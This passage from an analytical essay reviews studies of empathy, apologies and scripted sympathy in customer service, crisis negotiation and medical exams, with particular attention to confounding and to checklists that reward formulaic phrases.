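Ratings varied widely across the three kinds of takeover, but empathy hardly varied, so average empathy can't explain the difference in ratings. Effort is a more likely explanation. With frustrated customers, workers sent fewer messages, did less to find out what was wrong and offered poorer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw these chats as beyond repair. Templated sympathy apparently takes so little effort that workers kept it up even as they cut back on everything else.

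None of this shows that empathy is useless. A better test would compare frustrated customers who got tailored sympathy with those who got a template. Wang and colleagues had the language model score each customer's negative sentiment in every round of the chat, but they don't report whether it fell faster after more empathetic replies.

They explain their coding with a chat that closely resembles the double charge. A customer who had paid 653 got back only 598. The AI agent said it was "deeply sorry for the problem you have met", then told the customer there was no issue with the refund. A human worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. The customer thanked the worker twice. The worker got 2 for empathy, the score for a template, and 3 for the solution.

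### Why apologies cluster in bad calls

The low ratings from frustrated customers illustrate a problem in most studies of recorded service. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with one on a similar topic in which the customer's first message had a similar tone. But a chat entered the frustrated group only because the customer became frustrated later, and many of the matching chats presumably went smoothly. Some of the 0.93-point gap in ratings would therefore exist even if neither the AI agent nor the worker had made matters worse.

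The same problem arises with apologies, because agents apologise more when things are going badly. Suppose a contact centre takes 1,000 calls about mild problems and 1,000 about serious ones, and agents apologise in 30 per cent of the mild cases and 80 per cent of the serious ones. Suppose also that apologies have no effect, and that 90 per cent of customers with mild problems and 40 per cent of those with serious ones end the call calm.

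| Problem | Calls with an apology | Calm at the end | Calls without an apology | Calm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 270 | 700 | 630 |
| Serious | 800 | 320 | 200 | 80 |
| All | 1,100 | 590 (54%) | 900 | 710 (79%) |

A negative correlation between apologies and calm customers doesn't show that apologies irritate people. Even if an apology calmed an extra 5 customers in every 100, the figure for calls with an apology would be 59 per cent, still 20 points below the figure for calls without one. A manager who looked only at the bottom row would therefore conclude that apologising makes customers angry, even if it calmed some of them.

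The bias can also go the other way. An agent with a refund to offer may write more warmly, and a polite customer may get a kinder reply than a rude one. Researchers may then mistake the effect of the refund or the customer's good temper for an effect of sympathy.

The most reliable solution is to randomise who gets the apology, as the Uber experiment did. Alibaba's experiment instead randomised whether workers supervised an AI agent, so it gives a sound estimate of the effect of supervision but not of showing more empathy.

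Without randomisation, researchers can compare cases that are equally serious. In the example, this gives the right answer, because within each row the same share of customers end up calm with or without an apology. But real cases are harder to match, because their seriousness varies across more than two levels and an agent may hear distress in a caller's voice that the transcript doesn't record.

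Following a conversation in order also helps, since an apology can't have caused anger that came before it. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent may apologise when she senses the customer is about to lose his temper.

### Airport staff on film

Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018), in *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness*, analysed real conversations in sequence and then ran an experiment that randomised the wording. The conversations came from *Airline*, a television series about easyJet staff in Britain and Southwest staff in the United States dealing with passengers' problems. The researchers divided 102 encounters into 373 segments of 20 to 60 seconds.

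The researchers measured two kinds of talk by counting words, giving more weight to stronger words. Problem-solving words included "because", "investigate" and "transfer". Relational words included "sorry", "appreciate" and "hello". Coders then watched the footage without sound and judged each passenger's satisfaction from face, posture and gestures. These ratings measure de-escalation more directly than a purchase or a questionnaire does.

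Problem-solving talk went with greater satisfaction, especially late in the encounter, but the link was weaker when staff used a lot of relational talk. In the fitted model, the gain in satisfaction from one more unit of problem-solving talk is about

(0.13t − 0.03) − (0.09t + 0.01)R.

Here t is the segment's position in the encounter, from 1 to 5, and R is the amount of relational talk, in standard deviations above or below the average. In the fifth segment, the gain is about 0.6 with average relational talk, about 1.5 with relational talk two standard deviations below average, and about −0.3 with relational talk two standard deviations above. The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Smiles and other displays of positive feeling weakened the link in the same way.

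Relational talk had no significant effect of its own, so the pattern doesn't show that the apologies annoyed passengers. It could also come from confounding. An employee with no seats left to offer may keep explaining and apologising, which raises both word counts while the passenger grows more upset. Marinova and colleagues adjust for the passenger's satisfaction in the previous segment and make further statistical corrections, but these can't rule out every such case. The word counts are also crude. The word "because" counts as problem-solving even in an explanation of why nothing can be done.

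Their experiment is more convincing on this point. They recruited 568 Americans who had flown in the previous two years and played each of them a conversation about either a lost bag or a missed flight. The agent used either a lot of problem-solving talk or a little, and either a lot of relational talk or a little. Her word count and the passenger's outcome were the same in every version.

| Increase in satisfaction from more problem-solving talk | Lost bag | Missed flight |
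|---|---|---|
| With little relational talk | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| With a lot of relational talk | 0.21 | 0.44 |

All of these gains except the 0.21 are statistically significant. When the agent did little to solve the problem, more relational talk did not significantly change satisfaction. When she did a lot, it lowered satisfaction by 0.39 for the lost bag and 0.43 for the missed flight.

This experiment comes close to comparing two replies to the double charge, a plain refund and a refund with several sentences of sympathy, and the result favours the plain refund. University of Missouri's *Problem-solving, not relational work, leads to higher customer satisfaction, MU study finds* quotes Marinova concluding that "apologies don't move things forward". That may be true, but the experiment varied relational talk as a whole, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from apologies.

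A text-to-speech program also voiced both the agent and the passenger. If people discount sympathy from machines, a human voice might have done less harm. Keeping the number of words constant rules out length as the cause, but it also means that sympathetic words replaced others that might have been more useful.

### Angry complaints on social media

Herhausen, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Complaint De-Escalation Strategies on Social Media*, found more benefit in sympathy. They studied 682 exchanges on the Facebook pages of 30 German service companies, 5,068 on an American airline's Facebook page, and 564 on a British retailer's Twitter account. In each exchange, a customer complained and the company replied. The researchers checked whether the customer then expressed gratitude, for example with "thank" or "appreciate".

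Customers whose complaints contained words such as "furious" were less likely to express gratitude. These highly aroused customers expressed more gratitude when the company's reply showed more empathy. Herhausen and colleagues estimated that the probability of gratitude rose by up to 90 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in empathy. With calmer customers, empathy made no difference in two of the field samples but helped in the third.

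These figures depend heavily on how the researchers measured empathy. They used the percentage of words in the reply that appeared on a list of 112 entries, which includes "understand", "frustrat" and "sympath", but also "fix", "resolv" and "help". A reply that says "We have fixed it" therefore scores as empathetic, though the customer may be grateful for the repair itself. "Sorry" isn't on the list, because the researchers counted apologies separately.

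They measured active listening by how closely the company's style matched the customer's. For each of nine kinds of function word, such as pronouns, articles and negations, they calculated

match = 1 − |customer's share − company's share| / (customer's share + company's share),

with a tiny constant added to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. The overall score is the average of the nine. In one of their invented examples, personal pronouns make up 21.7 per cent of the words in a complaint. A reply in which they make up 17.0 per cent scores 0.88 for pronouns, and an impersonal reply with none scores 0. Over all nine kinds of word, the two replies score 0.66 and 0.36. Both promise a solution, but neither provides one.

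Matching is a strange test of listening, because a reply can match the customer's pronouns without showing any understanding of her problem. Even so, highly aroused customers expressed more gratitude when the matching was closer. Calmer customers did too, but only up to a point, after which gratitude became less likely as matching increased.

The German sample could exaggerate the benefits because the researchers included only exchanges in which the customer answered the company. It leaves out customers who found the reply so irritating that they gave up. A customer's thanks can also be sarcastic or a matter of convention.

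Companies may also write more warmly when they have something to offer. To deal with this, Herhausen and colleagues randomly varied the wording in three experiments with about 2,000 participants in total. Both active listening and empathy reduced negative arousal, and both made highly aroused participants more grateful, even though the company had not solved the problem. This is fairly good evidence that sympathetic wording can help before a problem is solved, although the participants presumably had no money of their own at stake.

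The airport experiment seems to contradict this, but relational talk did harm there only when the agent was already doing a lot to solve the problem. On social media, the company's first public reply often just asks the customer to continue in private, so sympathy has little problem-solving to interrupt. Sympathy also takes up less of the customer's time in writing, where they can skim it instead of waiting for an agent at a desk to finish speaking.

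Neither study compared a generic expression of sympathy with a specific one. Packard and Berger (2021) come closer in *How Concrete Language Shapes Customer Satisfaction*, which combines experiments with an analysis of more than 1,000 real exchanges between customers and employees. Customers were more satisfied and bought more when employees used concrete words. They attribute this to customers taking concrete language as a sign that the employee is listening.

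By that account, "the second payment on your card" should work better than "your issue". But the comparison is about how specific an employee's language is in general, not about apologies in particular. An employee can also name the second payment and still refuse to refund it.

### Helplines and police negotiators

Herhausen and colleagues based their advice on models of crisis negotiation, in which negotiators listen actively and show empathy before trying to solve the problem. They write that the FBI's negotiation unit recognized this order in 1997. Earlier writers on negotiation had mostly concentrated on solving the problem.

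*Which Helper Behaviors and Intervention Styles Are Related to Better Short-Term Outcomes in Telephone Crisis Intervention?* (Mishara et al., 2007) covers 1,431 crisis calls that observers listened to silently at 14 American helplines. Empathy, respect, a supportive approach and working on the problem with the caller were associated with better outcomes, but active listening was not.

This is a problem for a checklist, because active listening is easier to break down into countable behaviours than respect is. A grader can tick off a paraphrase, but has to judge the whole call to decide whether the helper respected the caller. That judgement may be biased, because an observer may think better of a helper after hearing the caller grow calmer. Helpers may also find it easier to show empathy to callers who are already responding well, so the study can't establish that empathy produced the better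 outcomes.

Conversation analysts study a smaller unit, the reply that immediately follows a particular phrase. In *Should Police Negotiators Ask to "Talk" or "Speak" to Persons in Crisis?* (2020), Sikveland and Stokoe studied recordings of British police negotiators with people who were threatening suicide. Negotiators often proposed to "talk", which people in crisis tended to resist. They resisted less when the negotiator proposed to "speak".

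Comparing the replies that immediately follow each verb leaves less room for other causes than comparing whole calls. Confounding is still possible, because negotiators choose their words in response to what the person has just said and may use "speak" at more promising moments. An experiment could randomise the verb, at least in calls where much less is at stake. A scorecard that recorded only whether the negotiator had offered a conversation would give the same mark for either verb.

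## Interviews with people who are graded on empathy and people who receive it

A recorded call shows what an agent said but not whether she meant it or why she said it, so researchers have to ask. Much of this research involves medical students, who are probably the closest human parallel to a model being trained against a checklist. In an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a student goes through a series of short stations, many of which have a simulated patient, a person trained to act out an illness. Examiners mark the student on a standard form that often includes empathy, and students learn what earns marks and practise it.

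### Marks for saying the words

The writer Leslie Jamison worked as a simulated patient. Atkins and Roberts (2018), in *Assessing institutional empathy in medical settings*, quote her account of item 31 on her checklist, "Voiced empathy for my situation/problem". Students had to say the right words to get credit. She heard "that must be really hard" about a dying baby, about the fear of a seizure in a grocery store, and about an infection that was evidence of an affair. She came to find the remarks "aggressive in their formulaic insistence".

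This is how a phrase that would pass in any conversation sounds to the person receiving it. But Jamison's position was unusual because she heard it from one student after another. Each student may have said it to her only once, and a real patient with a dying baby would not have heard the other versions.

Atkins and Roberts quote this advice to students from a set of guidelines on clinical communication: "Work out exact phrases which demonstrate empathy in specific situations".

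Wear and Varley (2008), in *Rituals of verification*, explain why exams might encourage ritual. Simulated patients aren't really worried or dependent on anyone, while students are vulnerable because an examiner is watching them, and they often fall back on formulaic behaviour associated with good communication. Wear and Varley accept that simulation is important in teaching, but doubt that it can provide evidence of empathy below the surface. Their article is a debate piece and doesn't measure this behaviour.

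### Empathic dissonance

For *'I'm sorry to hear that'* (2020), Laughey, Brown and Finn interviewed 19 physician associate students at two British medical schools. Physician associates are health professionals with a shorter medical education than doctors. The students described pressure to make sympathetic remarks that they didn't feel. A supervising GP had corrected one student several times for not telling patients "I feel sorry for you", which the student thought would sound robotic. Another got negative feedback in a mock exam for showing no empathy to someone who the student thought didn't need it.

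The researchers named this discomfort empathic dissonance. Students feel they should say the phrase, know they don't mean it, and worry that the patient can tell.

Laughey and colleagues report that students freely admitted to "tick-box" empathy in exams. One student said that an empathic statement sounds false in an exam "because you have to tick the box", and expected to offer patients in primary care more than a passing comment.

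Laughey, Atkinson et al. (2021), in *Empathy in Medical Education*, heard much the same from 13 senior medical students and 9 tutors. One student described dropping in "oh that must be really hard?" to tick a box, and added that everyone is under a lot of stress. Some tutors disliked the formula too. One warned against giving students stock phrases that they then stick to, and another wanted to assess empathy over a longer period instead of on a single day.

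These students knew that saying an empathic phrase was different from feeling empathy, and at least one planned to drop the phrase after the exam, which may be harder than it sounds. In *Being kind in unkind spaces*, a study of how educators and first-year medical students see empathy training, a student called Blake recalls telling a good friend he was really sorry that a delivery app hadn't had the friend's breakfast sandwich. Blake was taken aback to find himself using what he called his "doctor voice". This is one anecdote, but it has something in common with users' complaints that ChatGPT gave them comfort they hadn't asked for.

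Interviews like these are good evidence of how people perform a ritual and how it feels to them. They can't show how often students fake empathy or how often the faking fails, because the researchers collected quotations and themes from volunteers, not counts from a representative sample. The interviewers also steered the conversation somewhat. In the study of physician associates, they asked for comments on the teaching of empathic statements and introduced the distinction between empathy from the head and from the heart. Both studies recruited at Hull York Medical School, so they are not fully independent.

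### Sounding sincere for the examiner

If a checklist produces formulaic empathy, one fix is to mark down candidates who sound formulaic. Atkins and Roberts analysed video recordings of a British licensing exam in which examiners seem to have done something like this. Successful candidates used empathy phrases more often than unsuccessful ones. But when examiners watched clips afterwards, they often criticised candidates for sounding formulaic, with phrases such as "I understand why you would be worried".

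Atkins and Roberts think the problem was the wording around the phrases and the melody of the voice. It can't have been the number of phrases, since the best candidates used more of them. One candidate who got full marks had a patient who was annoyed that he couldn't get a particular medicine on the National Health Service. She told him, "do you know what i really do understand that", with her pitch and volume rising and falling together, then added that it was frustrating when friends had been allowed to have it.

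Another candidate, of South Asian origin, was talking to a mother worried about how her partner's brother cuddled her son. He told her "i can see why you are concerned", said it wasn't something to take lightly, and said he could see where she was coming from. He scored 1 out of 3 for interpersonal skills. His pitch stayed low and fairly flat, which can sound uncaring in local British English. In Hindi, and in English influenced by North Indian languages, low pitch conventionally conveys respect or bad news.

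Comparing two candidates gives only weak evidence, particularly as their marks were for the whole consultation and the second had a much more difficult case. But the comparison suggests that candidates can adapt to an examiner who dislikes formulas by adding "really" and "do you know what", which fit any complaint as well as "I understand" does and don't require closer listening. The remark about friends is different because it wouldn't fit another patient. Someone who has learned the approved words but not the local intonation loses marks for seeming insincere. A contact centre that fails agents for sounding scripted could likewise lead some agents to learn new stock phrases and penalise others for their intonation.

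### Checklist marks and patients' ratings

These concerns matter because checklist marks may not reflect what patients think. In one communication exam, trained raters used a checklist to record whether specific behaviours were present in 100 encounters, and lay volunteers standing in for patients rated the communication. For four of the exam's five cases, the checklist scores did not correlate significantly with the volunteers' ratings.

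This is a direct but fairly weak test of presence criteria. If the encounters were divided evenly, each case had only 20, so a correlation would have to be above about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The result makes a very strong correlation unlikely in those four cases, but a moderate one is still possible.

Simulated patients can judge better than the volunteers how the phrases come across, because they are the ones who hear them. For *Medical communication*, Laughey, Sangvik Grandal and Finn interviewed 18 of them at Hull York and Durham. They generally welcomed empathic statements, and one recommended the generic "that must be really difficult for you", but they objected to hollowness. One said it was very clear when a student had simply remembered that a statement was due. Another recalled a student whose impassive face didn't match her words.

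So simulated patients don't want students to stop saying these phrases. It is harder to tell whether they can spot the insincere ones as well as they think they can. A simulated patient who mistook an insincere remark for a sincere one wouldn't know to mention it in an interview. She also knows that the student is being marked, which gives her a reason for suspicion that most patients don't have. Researchers could test how well simulated patients judge sincerity by asking students after each station which remarks they had meant, and asking the simulated patients to guess.

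Another problem is that students may behave differently when they know the patient is acting. *Impact of simulated patient-based communication training vs. real patient-based communication training* compares 146 students in three groups. One group trained with simulated patients, one with real patients, and one with "incognito" patients whom the students believed to be real. Each group's patients rated the students' empathy from 1 to 5, with 1 being the best.

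| Patients | Students | Average score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 49 | 1.65 |
| Real | 53 | 2.14 |
| Incognito | 44 | 2.33 |

The simulated patients gave significantly better ratings than either of the other groups. Generosity alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the incognito patients were presumably playing a part too and gave lower ratings. Students may put on more empathy when they know they are in an exercise, or raters may be kinder when everyone knows they are there to teach. Either way, a good score from a simulated patient probably overstates how empathetic the student will seem to a real one.

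### Which rules call-centre agents keep

Call-centre agents have to please the person grading them and finish quickly. *Linguistic Regulation and Interactional Reality* (Hultgren, 2008) examines how agents respond to rules about how to talk to customers, using real calls from Britain and Denmark, interviews and company material. Counting behaviour in calls shows how often agents follow a rule, which interviews alone can't do reliably.

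Agents at a Scottish call centre had been trained in a range of ways to build rapport. According to Open University's *The language of call centres and why it can offend the ears*, they clearly preferred using the customer's name, which was the quickest and let them keep the call under control. The agents had targets for call length and the number of calls they took each day. Open University's *Why do call centre staff use your name all the time, Chris* gives an estimate that cutting one second of call time per agent could save a business £2 million. The result is questions like "Can I have your telephone number, Chris?"

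The agents kept the quickest item they had been taught and used the slower ones less, which is a sensible response to two conflicting demands. But using a name can replace the other items only if nobody scores them separately. If a scorecard does, time pressure makes a stock sentence for each item more appealing.

Staff also seem to drop rules that don't suit local manners. In *Building rapport with customers across the world*, Hultgren finds that companies prescribed the same rapport-building style in Denmark, Britain, Hong Kong and the Philippines, whatever language the staff were speaking. Danish workers followed it significantly less than British workers, and she suggests this is because the two countries have different norms of politeness. Stricter enforcement by British managers could also explain the difference.

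In a press interview, a former Apple support worker told Lewis that the company had trained him to classify callers as thinkers, feelers, directors or entertainers and to give the response prescribed for each type. He said these responses often left customers angrier. Apple said it doesn't use a customer matrix. This is one man's recollection of a former employer, and he may mainly remember customers who were already difficult.

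### De-escalation from the patient's side

Patients and staff on a psychiatric ward usually see each other again the next day. Goodman, Papastavrou Brooks and colleagues (2020) asked 8 patients, 4 carers and 25 staff at a high-secure hospital in England what helps and hinders de-escalation (*Barriers and facilitators to the effective de-escalation of conflict behaviours*). Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research titled its NIHR Evidence summary after the main finding, *Strong patient-staff relationships reduce conflict*.

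"Reduce" is too strong a word for evidence from interviews and focus groups, because patients who are less often in conflict will also find it easier to get on with the staff. The study included three times as many staff as patients, so its conclusions may reflect the staff's view more than the patients'. The researchers plan to test whether a training package is feasible and, if it is, to run a randomised trial, which could settle the matter.

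If the finding is right, any scorecard that covers a single encounter will miss part of what calms a patient. A stock phrase might calm him if it comes from a nurse he trusts, while a better-chosen phrase from a stranger might do nothing. That trust would come from what the nurse did over the previous weeks, which a transcript of the incident wouldn't show. A caller with a billing complaint has no such history with the agent, so the agent has to calm the caller through words and actions on that call alone.

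Price, Baker and Bee (2018), in *Patient perspectives on barriers and enablers*, also sought patients' views on what makes de-escalation work. Their starting point was that staff still use riskier methods of control, even though de-escalation is the recommended first response to aggression in mental health settings around the world. Staff may be trying de-escalation too rarely, or it may be failing when they try it. Patients' accounts help to distinguish these explanations, because a nurse can honestly record an attempt at de-escalation that the patient never recognised as one. Ugwuocha, Neilson and colleagues (2026), in *De‐Escalation in United Kingdom Inpatient Mental Health Care*, still describe practice as inconsistent and the evidence as fragmented.

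### The practical case for scripts

Scripts can reasonably be defended, partly from the same interviews, because beginners need something to say. *Empathy, Introversion and the OSCE. Reflections of a 2nd Year Medical Student* describes an introverted student who finds it hard to appreciate other people's feelings. The student faces an exam of twelve ten-minute stations at a school that expects students to notice signs of suffering and respond with empathy. A memorised sentence would at least keep the conversation going while the student learns to notice more. Experienced doctors have less need of one, so this argument supports scripts as a temporary aid.

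Stock lines can also set a minimum of courtesy. One of the physician associate students watched a doctor tell a man on a trolley that he had lesions on his spine. The doctor gave him no plan and didn't ask whether he had anyone to talk to. The man thought he had been carrying his bags on the wrong shoulder. "I'm sorry to hear that" would have been an improvement, but he mainly needed someone to explain what a lesion was, so a script requiring an explanation would have helped him more than one requiring sympathy.

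Atkins and Roberts cite Smajdor and colleagues, who argue that medicine should aim for etiquette, meaning that doctors are clear and courteous, because true empathy is too much to demand. This would probably ease empathic dissonance. Students may feel like frauds when they have to prove compassion by saying "I'm sorry to hear that", but people are polite all day without embarrassment. The idea is close to Goffman's view of apology. The exam form would have to change its label from empathy to courtesy, and examiners would have to stop penalising candidates for failing to sound moved.

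It is less certain that scripts protect staff from strain. One physician associate student thought that many doctors use blanket statements to avoid becoming too involved emotionally. Another described a professional who seemed to understand completely when a patient was in tears over a cat, then laughed once she had left. The student called this false empathy, though the patient may well have gone home comforted, and the professional had presumably spared himself some distress. Laughey and colleagues point out that findings on burnout are mixed, with some studies finding that the most empathic doctors are at the greatest risk and others that they are the most resilient. Staff who know they are being insincere may also get less satisfaction from the work.

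These arguments support giving people a line to fall back on, but not punishing them for saying something else. A former Comcast agent told Lewis that managers marked agents down for not using very specific wording, and that three such marks in a month could lead to dismissal, although the company denies giving its agents scripts. A minimum of courtesy requires only that an agent say something civil, but under the rule he describes, an agent who thought of something better to say would have had good reason not to say it.
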